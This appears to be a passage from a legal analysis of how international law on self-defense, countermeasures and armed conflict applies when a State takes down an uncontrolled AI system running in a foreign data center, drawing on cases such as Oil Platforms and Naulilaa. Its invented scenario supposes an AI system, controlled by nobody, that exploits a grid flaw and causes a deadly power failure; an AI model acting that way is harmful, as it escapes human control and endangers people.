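An international armed conflict begins when one State engages in hostilities with another. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes concludes that Iran started one with the UAE and another with Bahrain by bombarding them, although it was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. By the same reasoning, a missile strike on a data center would probably start an armed conflict with the host State, even if the acting State insisted that it was targeting only the AI system, so the strike itself would have to comply with IHL.

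Suspending the 400 servers is unlikely to start a conflict. It is less clear whether cutting the power would, because lawyers disagree about how much disruption without physical damage amounts to hostilities.

If the host State consents to the takedown, the two States are not fighting each other. IHL can also apply to a conflict with a non-State group, but only if the group is organized and the violence is intense, and an AI system with no human members hardly fits that description. A takedown with consent may therefore fall outside all four tests as far as the host State is concerned. Uninvolved users there would have to rely on its domestic law and on human rights law.

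### How the tests combine

| Situation | Possible defense toward the host State | Does IHL apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Host State consents | None needed, within the terms of the consent | Only in an existing armed conflict |
| Not force; host State has committed a wrong | Countermeasure, or necessity | Only if there is an armed conflict |
| Not force; no State has committed a wrong | Necessity | Only if there is an armed conflict |
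| Force after an armed attack | Self-defense | Almost always |
| Force without an armed attack | None, unless necessity can excuse force | Almost always |

Self-defense and IHL apply together. O'Meara explains that the limits of self-defense apply throughout the defensive operation, alongside IHL's rules on targets. An attack can therefore be a reasonable response to the original threat and still be illegal because of the civilians it is likely to kill. It can also comply fully with IHL and be illegal because the State had no right to use force. Countermeasures and necessity are alternatives. A State that carries out a non-forcible takedown can plead both, and it needs only one to succeed to justify its conduct toward the host State.

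The last row of the table covers an AI system that causes serious harm short of an armed attack and can be stopped only by a forcible takedown. For most governments, neither self-defense nor countermeasures will excuse that takedown. This gap is much smaller for the United States, because it treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

### Common misclassifications

A takedown carried out with computers instead of missiles may still count as force. If a government defends the power cut as a countermeasure and the host State shows that deaths were expected, the defense may fail even if the response closely matched the original injury.

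A State can make the opposite mistake by claiming self-defense after suspending a few hundred servers. It then concedes that it used force and must prove that there was an armed attack, when it might have been able to justify the suspension as a countermeasure or might have needed no justification at all.

Blaming the host State because the attack came from its territory is more dangerous. The location of the servers does not make the host State the attacker. If the acting State responds by bombing the host's government facilities, the bombing may itself be an armed attack, and the host State may then defend itself by force.

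Advisers can also confuse the rules on choosing targets with the right to use force. If a foreign State's military trains its AI models in a commercial data center, the building may be a lawful target during a war with that State, but this use does not entitle anyone to start a war by bombing it.

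## Self-defense and the limit on total force

Under customary law, a State that has suffered an armed attack may use force in self-defense only if that force is necessary and proportionate. Necessity limits when the State may use force and what it may hit. Proportionality limits how much force the whole defensive operation may involve. The State must meet both conditions, so an adviser who concludes that a forcible takedown was unnecessary doesn't need to work out whether it was also disproportionate.

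### Force as a last resort

Force is necessary only if milder measures could not stop the attack on their own. O'Meara counts diplomacy, policing, retorsion and non-forcible countermeasures among these measures, along with some purely technical ones, such as firewalls and software patches, which protect the victim's own computers without entering anyone else's. The victim may not respond with force if these technical measures would defeat the attack completely and reliably, or if a cyber operation too mild to count as force would work.

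In the invented case, the acting State would have to explain why its grid operator could not just patch the flaw that the AI system had exploited. It may have a good answer, because a system that found one unknown flaw, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, may well find another. The acting State would also have to explain why it did not leave the host State to stop the system. In O'Meara's view, a host State that deals effectively with attackers on its territory removes the need for anyone else to use force there. If suspending the 400 servers remotely would end the threat, neither the power cut nor the missile strike could be necessary.

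The strictest statement of this condition comes from *Oil Platforms*, a case Iran brought against the United States. During the Iran-Iraq war, American forces attacked Iranian offshore oil installations in October 1987 and April 1988. The United States claimed self-defense, citing a missile that hit the ship *Sea Isle City* and a mine that damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the claim for both operations. The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what its security required, but the Court called necessity "strict and objective" and allowed no such discretion.

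The Court also found that earlier American conduct suggested the United States had not seen attacking the platforms as necessary. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but the Court found no sign that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. American forces had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", though nobody had previously identified it as a military target. A court could draw the same inference about a State that bombed a data center it had never mentioned to the host State. The attacking State might reply that a warning would have given someone time to copy the AI system elsewhere.

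In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an essay on the many legal meanings of proportionality, Schmitt accepts that a defender must choose the least harmful of its feasible options. But Schmitt thinks the defender has wide discretion in judging what is feasible and may take the danger to its own forces into account. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to allow any discretion. O'Meara's account, in which the victim State makes the first judgment and courts or other States later review it objectively, is easier to apply. The adviser should therefore write down, before the operation, why each less harmful method would fail.

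A response can also come too late to be necessary. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels there. The International Court of Justice noted that the American measures began months after the Salvadoran government had completely repulsed the rebels' major offensive in January 1981, when it was possible to remove the main danger without acting against Nicaragua. In the invented case, the power failure is already over, so the acting State needs evidence that the AI system is still attacking or is about to attack again.

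### A target connected with the attack

According to O'Meara, necessity also limits defensive force to military targets connected with the armed attack. This limit comes from the law of self-defense itself and applies in addition to IHL's rules on targets. Green and Waters (2015), in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions*, also find that the law of self-defense restricts force to military targets.

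In *Oil Platforms*, the United States argued that the platforms had gathered intelligence on passing ships, coordinated Iranian naval forces and served as bases for helicopter and small-boat attacks. The International Court of Justice found the evidence unconvincing for the platforms hit in 1987, and noted that the United States had offered none for those hit in 1988. A State that attacks a data center would need good evidence about the particular part it hits, and showing that a hostile system occupies 2 percent of the servers would not be evidence about the rest.

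Scholars disagree about how closely a target must be connected to the attack. In the Lieber Institute essay, Schmitt would let the defender strike other military assets that the attacking State values, to compel it to stop. This could help uninvolved users. If a foreign cyber command ran the AI system from a shared data center, the victim might strike a remote military base instead and leave the hospitals' servers alone. O'Meara would not allow a strike on the base unless it had some connection with the attack. Schmitt's wider choice of targets does not help against an AI system that nobody controls, because there is no government to compel.

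A State acting in self-defense must also use means that it can aim at the attacker. O'Meara gives the example of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If the worm may spread to computers that don't belong to the attacker, releasing it fails the necessity condition on its face. The State then can't justify the release by showing that the damage was modest, because the question of proportionality never arises. So a State should not release a worm into a cloud company's network to find copies of an AI model if the worm is likely to spread through other customers' machines.

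A worm that copied itself everywhere but switched off only the machines running the model would be a harder case. O'Meara's conclusion is a presumption, and a State could try to rebut it by showing that the code did nothing on other machines. That would be difficult to show in advance for a network the State had never had permission to examine.

Even a tool that a State can aim precisely may cause harm elsewhere, as when one service stops and others that rely on it fail. O'Meara deals with such harm under proportionality.

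### Two ways to measure proportionality

Proportionality under *jus ad bellum*, the law on when States may use force, covers the defensive operation as a whole, including its cyber and conventional parts. The defender doesn't have to respond in kind, so it may answer a cyber attack with a missile if it needs to. There is disagreement about what to compare the operation with. Kretzmer's *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013) distinguishes a "means-end" test, which compares the force used with the force required to achieve a legitimate defensive aim, from a "tit for tat" test, which compares it with the scale of the armed attack.

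Most recent writers prefer the means-end test. Schmitt considers the demand for equivalence a misreading, since equivalence belongs to other areas of law, such as countermeasures. O'Meara compares the response primarily with what is needed to halt, repel or possibly prevent the attack. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, object that tit for tat makes self-defense look like punishment. Kretzmer also generally favors the means-end test but thinks tit for tat might be more appropriate when the armed attack was limited.

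That exception could cover many AI incidents, most of which would be small even if they qualified as armed attacks. Suppose an AI system has caused one brief but deadly power failure, and only destroying the entire data center would prevent another. The means-end test might permit the strike, but the tit-for-tat test probably would not.

The result of the means-end test depends on which aims are legitimate. A defender might be entitled only to halt and repel the present attack, or also to protect itself from future attacks by the same enemy, or even to deter them. Kretzmer thinks most disputes about proportionality are really disputes about these aims. Suspending the 400 servers may be enough to halt an attack from them. Keeping the AI system from coming back might require the acting State to find and delete every copy of the model, perhaps at several data centers in different countries.

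Lubell and Cohen, citing the International Law Association's 2018 report on the use of force, accept prevention as an aim when the attack is part of a larger campaign that is set to continue. The acting State would then have to show that the attack is part of such a campaign. Deterrence might justify even more force, but it makes little sense against software that nobody controls. The strike might deter other developers from being careless, but those developers did not attack anyone.

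Lubell and Cohen also argue that the means-end test, as lawyers usually apply it, repeats the necessity condition. Whether a State used more force than it needed is the same question as whether all of the force was necessary. Even the smallest amount of force that works would fail a separate proportionality test if it did too much harm for what it achieved. In their example, a police officer can stop a traffic offender only by shooting. The shot may be necessary to enforce the law, but it is grossly disproportionate. If they are right, the means-end test gives uninvolved users no further protection once the acting State has shown that no gentler method would work.

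### What governments and judges compared

The oldest precedent is the British destruction of the *Caroline* in 1837, which never reached a court. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The commentary published by the International Law Commission (2007) quotes this passage and notes that the two governments closed the matter with an exchange of letters in 1842. Webster also required Britain to show that its forces had done nothing excessive, because the necessity that justified the raid also limited it. This requirement is close to the means-end test, since it compares the raid with the need for it and not with the damage the insurgents had done.

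Webster also wanted Britain to show that it could neither have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty on board nor simply have seized the vessel. So he did take uninvolved people into account, but as a reason to look for a gentler method.

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that self-defense permits only measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". It compared the United States' mining of Nicaraguan ports and its attacks on ports and oil installations with the aid Salvadoran rebels had received from Nicaragua. The Court was uncertain of the exact scale of that aid, but was sure that the American operations were out of proportion to it.

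In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice was answering a general question from the United Nations General Assembly, so it had no actual attack to compare with a response. It confirmed that customary law requires self-defense to be necessary and proportionate, and it treated respect for the environment as one element in deciding whether an action meets those conditions.

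The most detailed comparison is in *Oil Platforms*. In judging the April 1988 attacks on the platforms, the International Court of Justice considered all of Operation Praying Mantis, in which the United States also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other naval vessels and aircraft. The Court compared this with the mining of a single warship by an unidentified agency, which badly damaged the ship but did not sink it or kill anyone. It found that neither the whole operation nor the destruction of the platforms was proportionate. The smaller attack of October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

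In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court considered Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defense in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ugandan troops had taken airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from their own border. The Court doubted that these seizures were proportionate to the cross-border attacks Uganda complained of, or necessary to stop them.

In all three judgments the Court compared the response with the attack, which seems to fit a tit-for-tat test, though the means-end test would probably have given the same results. The United States did not obviously need to destroy two frigates to prevent more mines, and Uganda did not obviously need to take distant airports to stop raids across its border. The Court's remarks on proportionality were also unnecessary to the outcome, because in none of the three cases had it found an armed attack that would have justified self-defense.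 The two tests would give different results if only a massive response could stop a small attack, and none of the cases involved that situation. Until a court decides such a case, a cautious adviser should apply both tests and treat a response much larger than the attack as risky, even if nothing smaller would have worked.

### Whether harm to uninvolved users counts

In these three judgments, the Court did not mention civilian deaths or interrupted services when it assessed proportionality. In *Oil Platforms* it recorded Iran's statement that one complex had stopped producing oil for four years, but left the lost production out of its proportionality assessment. This is only weak evidence that such losses are irrelevant, because the United States had already lost on other grounds.

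Schmitt argues that civilian harm should be assessed under IHL, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. In the Lieber Institute essay, such harm matters to self-defense only when a State has several effective options, in which case it must pick the one that does the least harm. If only one option would work, the amount of civilian harm does not make it disproportionate under the law of self-defense, although the attack may still violate IHL.

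O'Meara, who set out this position at length in a 2021 book, counts much more harm. On this view, a defensive operation as a whole must not have excessive effects on civilians, other States or the international community, and harm to civilians is the clearest sign that a State has gone too far. O'Meara also includes harm to other States' public systems and infrastructure. The indirect effects of a cyber operation may matter more than the direct ones. If suspending one widely used service stops prescriptions at a clinic in another country, the adviser would have to count that harm.

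The two views lead to the same result whenever a less harmful method is available, because both require the acting State to use it. They differ when only a very harmful method would stop the AI system. An adviser who follows Schmitt would then move on to IHL, while one who follows O'Meara would still have to ask whether the defense was worth the harm.

A good reason to assess civilian harm only under IHL is that IHL already has a detailed rule for it, and lawyers who mix that rule with the law of self-defense may misapply both. It also seems unfair for a State to lose its right to defend itself because the attacker put its computers next to a hospital's. But an adviser applying the IHL rule looks at one attack at a time, and Schmitt agrees that the present law gives no basis for adding up civilian harm across a campaign. Suppose copies of the AI system run at ten data centers, and cutting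 the power to each would cause two deaths from delayed care. Under IHL, the adviser would assess each attack separately, counting two deaths each time. Nobody would have to justify the total of 20 except under a view like O'Meara's.

Lubell and Cohen describe the same gap in conventional war, using Israel's past operations in Gaza. As they present it, Israel argues that if each operation satisfies IHL, nothing in IHL requires assessing total civilian casualties. They find this troubling and propose that States weigh overall harm against their strategic goals throughout a conflict.

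Uninvolved users could also be left unprotected by either body of law if a takedown counted as force but did not begin an armed conflict. IHL would not apply, and under Schmitt's view the law of self-defense would not limit the harm to them once the acting State had shown that it had no gentler option. This would be rare but is conceivable for a remote power cut.

Counting overall harm also requires the limits of self-defense to continue to apply after the fighting starts, when the number of casualties becomes clear. O'Meara cites a 2020 chapter by the international lawyer Eliav Lieblich in support. Yoram Dinstein, whose textbook on self-defense Lubell and Cohen quote, thinks the defender may destroy the enemy's army regardless of proportionality once a war is raging. Lubell and Cohen reject his view as outdated but admit it is unclear whether States accept that the limits continue to apply.

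O'Meara's view has some support in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. If damage to the environment counts, damage to hospitals in an uninvolved country presumably should too. Kretzmer also sees a place for asking whether the harm outweighs the benefit to the defending State, and suspects that lawyers have neglected the question because they assume it belongs only to IHL. In a 2004 book quoted by Lubell and Cohen, Judith Gardam complained more broadly that writers constantly invoke proportionality as if its meaning were obvious, but rarely analyze it.

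The point is still far from settled. Lubell and Cohen want overall harm to count, but they present their principle as a proposal for how the law should develop. Schmitt's narrower version is closer to what the Court has compared. If an acting State follows only Schmitt's view, other governments may still judge it by O'Meara's.

### A three-week outage that kills no one

The disagreement is sharpest when a takedown causes major disruption but no deaths. Suppose the hospitals in the invented case have working backups. The acting State cuts the site's power, expecting no deaths but three weeks without service and $1 billion in losses to users. Assume that the earlier power failure, which killed four people and cost $80 million, was an armed attack, and that the data center outage counts as force.

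| Approach | What the adviser compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end, with civilian harm counted only in choosing a method | The power cut with other ways to stop the AI system | Proportionate if no less harmful method would work |
| Means-end, with overall civilian harm also counted | The outage with the benefit of stopping the AI system, after ruling out gentler methods | Depends on how bad the next attack would have been |
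| Tit for tat | The three-week outage with the nine-hour power failure | Unclear, because the outage costs far more but kills no one |

The outage still matters under Schmitt's approach because the defender must choose the least harmful option, and nothing in the essay limits "harm" at that stage to death and physical damage. If a two-day power cut would stop the AI system just as well, the three-week outage fails this requirement. If only the long outage would work, its length and cost no longer count against the acting State.

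They do under O'Meara's approach, and so do the neighboring State's lost card payments. But nobody has said how much disruption is too much. An adviser can reasonably say that three weeks of failed payments would be worth it to prevent another fatal power failure, but not to prevent an hour's delay on a railway. There is very little guidance for cases in between.

Under tit for tat, the adviser has to compare deaths with money and lost services. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice mentioned that nobody had died on the mined warship, which made the original attack look less serious. By the same reasoning, a response that kills no one should look less severe. The Court also measured the American response by the platforms, ships and aircraft destroyed. A power cut may damage no equipment, but it would be strange to call a $1 billion outage a small response for that reason.

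O'Meara warns that if the acting State cannot estimate the harm to civilians from a method, it may be unable to comply with proportionality, and would then be barred from using that method. This probably should not be read so literally that it rules out almost any takedown of a large commercial data center because nobody has a full list of its users. O'Meara is chiefly concerned with malware that spreads out of control, where the harm has no obvious upper limit. For a power cut at one site, the acting State can at least set rough bounds on the harm using past failures, such as the ones in Daejeon and Virginia.

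### Third States and Article 21

Article 21 of the ILC Articles excuses an act that is a lawful measure of self-defense taken in conformity with the United Nations Charter. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that a "lawful" measure must be necessary and proportionate, and must obey rules meant to restrain States absolutely, even in armed conflict. A disproportionate takedown therefore loses all protection under Article 21. If the acting State also broke a trade treaty with the host State during the operation, it would be responsible for that breach too.

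Article 21 applies mainly between the defending State and the State that attacked it. The Commission recognized that self-defense may also affect third States, but expressly left open all questions about that effect, including when, if ever, self-defense excuses a breach of an obligation owed to a neutral State. For guidance, it quoted the Court's statement in the nuclear weapons opinion that the law of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, whatever weapons the parties use. Neutrality law treats States that stay out of a war differently from those fighting it.

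In the invented case, the neighboring State whose card payments fail could make two arguments. It could say that its losses made the whole operation disproportionate, which O'Meara would accept and Schmitt would not. Or it could claim that the acting State violated its rights, but it would have to identify an obligation that the acting State owed it and broke. Causing the loss of a service that runs on computers in another country does not obviously breach any obligation. The claim would be stronger if the takedown also disabled machines on the neighboring State's own territory. The acting State could not assume that self-defense would excuse disabling them.

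A State that hosts the data center but did not commit the attack is in a similar position. According to O'Meara, supporters of the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine argue that the necessity of self-defense excuses the temporary breach of the host State's sovereignty. The Commission's commentary does not settle the question.

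## Countermeasures and the comparison with the injury suffered

If the host State has broken international law and the takedown does not amount to a use of force, the acting State can try to justify it as a countermeasure. The adviser then has to compare the takedown with the harm the acting State has already suffered. Self-defense, by contrast, is usually judged by how much force is needed to stop the attack. A countermeasure may therefore be excessive even if it does no more than is needed to stop the AI system.

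Under Article 51 of the International Law Commission (ILC) Articles, countermeasures "must be commensurate with the injury suffered", and a State taking them must consider "the gravity of the internationally wrongful act and the rights in question". The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* reprints the rule with the Commission's commentary and summaries of later cases.

### The wording of Article 51

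"Commensurate" is stricter than the Commission's first proposal, a 1996 draft that required only that countermeasures not be "out of proportion" to the wrong and its effects. By 2001 the Commission feared that wording the test in the negative would leave too much room for abuse. It still did not require exact equality, and a State may respond with a different kind of measure, such as trade restrictions after an environmental breach. But the Commission thought a response was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the original wrong, or a closely related one, which slightly favors answering one computer intrusion with another.

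"Injury suffered" covers harm that the host State's wrong has already done to the acting State, not harm the acting State only fears. The adviser also has to separate the host State's share of the harm from everyone else's. In a 2001 dispute over cotton yarn, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a country could not blame one member's imports for all the damage to its industry if other imports had caused part of it, and cited Article 51 in support. By the same logic, if copies of an AI system in three States together caused a power failure, the acting State could not count the whole loss against one of those States.

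If the host State's only wrong was failing to stop a private system, the injury should probably be counted from the moment the State knew of the danger and could have acted. In the invented case, the power failure that killed four people might not count as part of the injury if nobody had heard of the AI system before it.

"Gravity" means the seriousness of the breach. A host State that deliberately launched the attack has committed a more serious breach than one that ignored a warning, so the same $80 million loss would support a stronger response against the State that launched it. The Commission also considers the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects.

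"The rights in question" include the rights of the wrongdoer. In *Countermeasures*, the chapter of the United Nations volume that contains this commentary, the Commission explains that a State that breaks the law does not expose itself to countermeasures of unlimited severity. The host State can therefore rely on its own rights even when it is clearly at fault.

### What three tribunals compared

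The oldest of the leading cases arose in southern Angola, then a Portuguese colony. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, Portuguese troops at the frontier post of Naulilaa killed an official and two officers from the neighboring German colony. According to the published award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), the German governor ordered reprisals, and German forces attacked six Portuguese forts and posts, the last of them Naulilaa.

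In 1928 the arbitrators rejected Germany's claim that its attacks were lawful reprisals. Germany had no earlier wrong to respond to, because the deaths resulted from a misunderstanding, and it had made no demand before attacking. The arbitrators also found six attacks excessive as a response to three deaths. They did not need to decide whether a reprisal must roughly match the offense, because one "out of all proportion" to it was unlawful in any case.

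Such attacks could not be countermeasures today because they involved force, but the award is still useful on indirect harm. *Naulila 1914*, a history of the campaign, recounts how Kwanyama forces under King Mandume used the Portuguese defeat to drive the colonial troops out of southern Angola. Portugal wanted Germany to pay for that as well. The arbitrators generally limited compensation to direct damage, but they included the part of the indirect damage that Germany should have expected. If a takedown does not qualify as a countermeasure, the acting State could likewise owe hospitals compensation for harm it should have foreseen, even if it never touched their equipment.

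The second case, the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), was about airline routes. That year, Pan American Airlines planned to fly passengers from the American west coast to Paris by way of London, where they would change to a smaller plane. France objected that a 1946 agreement with the United States did not allow the change of plane. In response, the United States moved to stop all Air France flights to Los Angeles.

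The arbitrators compared the two sides' losses, and the French airline stood to lose rather more than Pan American. But they also considered the principle at stake, because the United States had similar air agreements with many other countries, and accepting the French position could have damaged its policy there too. They concluded that the American measure was not "clearly disproportionate", but admitted that this was a rough judgment because neither side had supplied enough evidence. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, agreed with the legal analysis but had serious doubts about the result.

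Private airlines bore the losses in that comparison. This suggests that an adviser assessing a takedown's proportionality should count losses to private companies in the host State, along with any harm to its government.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary had wrongly abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version and diverted most of the river into a canal on its territory. The Court held the diversion disproportionate despite Hungary's earlier breach. It considered Hungary's loss of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the river, rather than totaling each side's losses, and noted the continuing effect on the ecology of the Szigetköz, a wetland on the Hungarian bank.

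The German and Czechoslovak measures both failed the proportionality test, for different reasons. Germany's attacks were far too large for the incident that prompted them. Czechoslovakia took control of something that Hungary had an equal right to use, which was disproportionate regardless of the sums of money involved.

### How far a data center resembles the Danube

A lawyer for the host State would certainly cite the Danube case, because cutting the power to a shared data center also lets one State decide for everyone whether a common resource is available. The effects can also long outlast the original dispute.

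The Danube, though, was shared between States, each with its own legal right to the water. The Court relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which described the "perfect equality" of the States along a navigable river. The tenants of a commercial data center share it under contracts with the company that runs it. The neighboring State whose shops depend on the payment company has no recognized right to an equitable share of servers in another country. Czechoslovakia also diverted the water for its own use, mainly to generate electricity, whereas an acting State that cuts power to a data center doesn't gain use of the servers.

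The comparison would be much closer if two governments had set up the data center jointly by treaty, or if the acting State disabled an undersea cable or a power plant that several States had agreed to share. For an ordinary commercial site, the case mainly shows that a takedown can be disproportionate even if it causes little financial loss. Losing access to the host State's hospital records for two days might cost very little, but a tribunal that followed the Court's approach would also consider what the records were used for.

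### When the injury is still small

The main practical difference from self-defense, as Arimatsu and Schmitt point out, is that a State may have to refrain from a countermeasure that could end a hostile cyber operation, because the consequences would be excessive compared with the harm suffered so far.

Suppose the AI system in the invented case has caused only one 20-minute power failure, with no injuries and $1 million in losses. The host State knows about the system and refuses to act. Only a 48-hour power cut to the whole site would stop the system, at a cost of $120 million. Nobody expects deaths, because the hospitals have working backups. Assume also that the cut does not count as force. The response would cost 120 times as much as the injury, so it would very likely fail as a countermeasure under Article 51, even though no milder measure would work. Self-defense would not justify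 the cut either, because a 20-minute power failure falls far short of an armed attack.

A countermeasure is compared with the injury already suffered because other governments can check that injury more easily than a forecast by a State that wants to act. This matters because any breach of international law, even a minor one, can justify a countermeasure, and the injured State takes the measure on its own judgment before any court has looked at the dispute. The rule can look perverse, since the acting State apparently has to wait until the AI system has hurt it badly enough.

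To justify a larger response, the acting State could rely on the airline case and argue that keeping foreign software out of its power grid is a matter of principle. That might justify a response somewhat greater than the injury, which is all the arbitrators allowed in 1978, but it gives little support for one 120 times as great. The State could also present the power failure as part of a series of operations. Dias accepts that several closely connected cyber operations by the same State may form one continuing wrongful act, so that the victim can respond before the next one. This helps justify the timing of the response but does little to increase the injury suffered so far.

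A smaller countermeasure that does not harm uninvolved users, such as withholding payments that the acting State owes the host State, would often be better. If that would be too slow, the adviser should turn to the plea of necessity, which depends on future danger.

A countermeasure does not have to be the only way to end the wrong. Judge Vereshchetin noted in his dissent in the International Court of Justice's Danube case that the Commission had set that condition for necessity but not for countermeasures. The availability of a less harmful alternative can still affect whether a countermeasure is proportionate. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), according to the United Nations summary, the tribunal found a Mexican tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued the same aim without impairing its protections for foreign investors. Similarly, a State would have trouble justifying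 cutting power to the whole building if suspending the 400 servers would stop the AI system.

### Whether the purpose can enlarge the allowance

Under Article 49, a State may take countermeasures only to induce the wrongdoing State to comply with its obligations to stop the wrong and repair the damage, not to punish it. A takedown fits this purpose awkwardly because the acting State removes the danger itself instead of pressing the host State to do so.

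Dias argues that such direct action still qualifies. On this reading, to "induce" compliance can include securing it, and in some cases pressure and direct action can't be distinguished. Dias gives the example of Costa Rica, where ransomware attacks in 2022 paralyzed the tax and customs systems and kept doctors from seeing patients' records. If a State was responsible for the attacks or for failing to stop them, Dias thinks Costa Rica could have tried to disable the computers used to launch them. This is probably right, since countermeasures are attractive against cyber operations largely because they can disable the attacker's computers. A host State could still object that it hasn't complied with anything if someone else switched the AI system off.

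A more consequential disagreement is about how large the response may be. The United States, Ireland and Japan have said that proportionality should take into account what is needed to induce compliance. A response could then exceed the injury if a smaller one would not work. Denmark and the *Tallinn Manual* seem to accept this for cyber operations. Austria once went further and suggested that necessity should replace proportionality as the test.

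The Commission took the opposite position. Under its commentary, a countermeasure that serves the proper purpose must still be proportionate to the injury suffered. Dias agrees, and warns that letting the purpose determine the scale of the response could legitimize excessive or punitive measures and escalate disputes. Dias also checked the sources that the *Tallinn Manual* experts cited for their view and concluded that those sources support the opposite view. Schmitt edited the manual, but the 2021 article with Arimatsu also rejects measuring a countermeasure by the response needed to end the wrong.

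World Trade Organization arbitrators made a similar distinction in 2009, in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. They said that the purpose of inducing compliance doesn't by itself determine how large a countermeasure may be. The decision is only indirect support because the arbitrators were applying a trade agreement, but they relied on the distinction between Articles 49 and 51.

The American view is attractive because a countermeasure too weak to change anything is useless, but it allows the victim to do more harm the more stubborn the wrongdoer is, including to people who have no influence over the wrongdoer. This problem is worse for takedowns. If "induce" covers direct action and the purpose also sets how much harm is allowed, the acting State may do whatever is needed to switch off the AI system. That is close to the means-end test for self-defense, except that the State does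 not have to show an armed attack.

An adviser should therefore follow the Commission's view, under which the $120 million power cut is very likely unlawful. A government that held the American view could defend the cut, but it should expect other States to disagree.

### Other States' losses and third parties' rights

A takedown may do most of its harm in a country outside the dispute. In its commentary on Article 51, the Commission wrote that the position of other affected States "may also be taken into consideration". An adviser may therefore count the neighboring State's failed card payments but is not clearly required to. The Commission did not say how much weight to give such harm. In the extracts it reproduced from the airline and Danube cases, the tribunals weighed only the positions of the two States in dispute.

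Leaving these losses out would still be unwise. A tribunal could count them later, and Dias recommends more precaution for cyber countermeasures than for others because their effects spread easily. The State that takes the countermeasure makes the first assessment, and a court would later judge it in light of the circumstances at the time. A written estimate of the neighboring State's losses would therefore be useful evidence even if the law did not require one.

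Third parties with rights of their own have firmer protection, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the wrongdoing State. But a third party that suffers a loss without any breach of its rights has no complaint on this ground. In the Commission's example, a State lawfully suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure, and companies that depended on the trade go bankrupt. The Commission considered such effects impossible to avoid entirely. The size of the companies' losses does not change this result, although it may still matter to proportionality.

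*Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008) depended on this distinction between rights and interests. During a long dispute with the United States over sugar, Mexico taxed drinks made with high-fructose corn syrup, a sweetener that competes directly with sugar (Whitsitt 2009, *Tribunal rejects the Defense of Countermeasures*). An American producer and its Mexican subsidiary sued. Mexico argued that the North American trade agreement gave investors only a procedure for suing, while the rights they enforced belonged to the United States. If so, a countermeasure against the United States could suspend those rights.

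In a decision published through ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, the tribunal held that the investors had rights of their own. It thought it would be strange for a company to sue in its own name and keep the compensation if the right belonged to someone else. It distinguished the airline case because the rights there belonged to the two governments, and Air France had only an interest. The tribunal did not decide whether the tax was proportionate, and under its holding even a proportionate countermeasure would have been no defense against the company's claim.

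Tribunals have disagreed on this. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal, which had ruled on the same tax about two months earlier, regarded the substantive rights as belonging to the investors' home State, so it considered whether the tax met the conditions for a countermeasure.

### Force and fundamental human rights

Under Article 50, a countermeasure may not involve force or the threat of force, however serious the original wrong was. In *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), a tribunal held that Suriname had threatened force and that the threat could not be excused as a countermeasure. An acting State that threatens to bomb the data center unless the host State shuts down the AI system could not excuse that threat as a countermeasure either. In Dias's view, the bar applies to even the slightest military force, though some scholars would allow minimal force.

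Countermeasures also may not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. Lawyers agree that these rights include the right to life and the ban on torture, but disagree about which others count as fundamental. The Commission's commentary cites a United Nations committee's 1997 warning about economic sanctions, which distinguished pressure on a country's rulers from suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. Dias thinks the label "fundamental" matters less than whether the acting State would breach a human rights obligation that binds it. On that approach, even a right that is not fundamental could bar a takedown, but only if the acting State owed the obligation to the people affected.

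That condition may exclude many users abroad. Human rights treaties generally bind a State toward people within its jurisdiction, and it is disputed whether a State brings people abroad within its jurisdiction merely by disabling a computer they depend on. A government that interprets jurisdiction narrowly could argue that it owes nothing under these treaties to patients in the host State. The Commission's reference to sanctions suggests a broader view, since the victims of sanctions usually live outside the territory of the States that impose them.

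Article 50 also preserves the inviolability of diplomatic archives, so an embassy that keeps its records at the site has a protection that ordinary customers lack. Reading or seizing the records would clearly violate it, but it is less clear that an outage would.

### A hospital, a foreign bank and an investor

The table applies these rules to a hospital in the host State, a bank in the neighboring State that uses the data center, and a foreign company that has invested in the data center and can rely on an investment treaty.

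| User | Proportionality under Article 51 | Rights and interests under Article 49 | Limits in Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its losses count as part of the effect on the host State | Normally only an interest | Bars a takedown that amounts to force, or that breaches a duty to protect patients' lives |
| Foreign bank | The acting State may count its losses | Normally only an interest; its home State may have rights | Little help for lost money |
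| Investor | Its losses count if they fall on the host State; otherwise the acting State may count them | Keeps any rights that the acting State owes it | Little help for lost money or equipment |

Article 50 matters most for the hospital, whose contract with the cloud company gives it no right against a foreign government under international law. If the takedown would probably kill patients, the acting State risks using force and breaching the patients' right to life, and under Article 50 a countermeasure excuses neither. If the hospital has working backups and would only have to postpone appointments, its losses are one factor in the proportionality assessment.

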